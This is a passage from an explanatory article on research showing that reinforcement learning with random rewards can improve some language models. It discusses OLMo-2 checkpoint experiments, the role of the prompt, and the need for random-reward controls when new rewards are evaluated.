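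Gains on new problems are better evidence because the model can't have memorised them. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained versions of OLMo-2 saved at different points in its development on synthetic arithmetic problems. A version from the end of general pretraining gained an average of 79.5 points with correct scores but only 4.3 with random ones. The next version, which had a little further training on more specialised data, gained an average of 26.8 points with random scores, starting from 13.5%. The specialised data may still have made the model familiar with this type of problem.

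The effect was unreliable. Only four of the eight runs behind that average reached high accuracy, between 59% and 77.5%. Across 12 versions from the specialised stage, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three versions gained more than 10 points.

### The same scores, different learners

Mao and colleagues trained two of these versions on identical answers with identical random scores to separate the effect of the model from that of its answers. The earlier version came from the end of general pretraining, and the later one from the start of the specialised stage. Each row of the table covers 16 runs.

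| Source of answers | Version trained | Initial accuracy | Average gain (points) | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from both sets of answers. Both versions had the same number of correct answers that happened to get a good score, so that number can't explain the difference. The 80% result came from an unusual run, which alone accounts for 4.2 of the 4.5 points of average gain. The other 15 runs gained about 0.4 points on average. The comparison with the later version's own answers is more convincing because its average doesn't depend on a single run.

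In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the mathematics questions with random tokens. When the prompt still included the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Evidently, the model could improve without solvable problems as long as the prompt led it to behave as if it were solving one. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that it may simply have learned a more reliable way of producing answers.

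Together, these experiments suggest that the gains come mainly from behaviour the models already had, with clipping and familiar test questions contributing in some settings. It remains unclear how random updates select useful behaviour so often in some models. *Checking the Checkers* also describes this question as open, because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping settings.

### What the optimiser can add to a trivial reward

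Random scores contain no information about which answers are correct. Mao and colleagues prove that if the scores and all training decisions are independent of correctness, replacing the answer checker with any other, even one that marks every right answer wrong, leaves the distribution of training runs unchanged. Any average improvement must therefore come from the model, the prompts and the update rule. Choosing the best of several runs by test accuracy violates the independence condition because the choice uses the correct answers.

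Random updates that average zero can still change average accuracy. Suppose a model answers correctly with probability 0.2, and an update either raises or lowers the log-odds of a correct answer by 1, with equal chance. The probability becomes 0.40 or 0.08, which averages 0.24. Starting from 0.8, the average falls to 0.76. This simple example doesn't reproduce the gains of strong language models.

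The coin-toss reward is unhackable, like every trivial reward, but we can't predict from this how training on it will affect a model. Under the same coin-toss reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved and several Llama models got worse. Neither Shao and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues used a KL penalty, which would have limited how far the models drifted during training.

The effect also makes informative rewards harder to evaluate. If a model gains 21 points from random scores, a similar gain from a new reward isn't good evidence that the reward is informative. In its summary for the ICML conference, *Spurious Rewards* therefore recommends testing new methods on several model families and including random or otherwise flawed rewards as controls.
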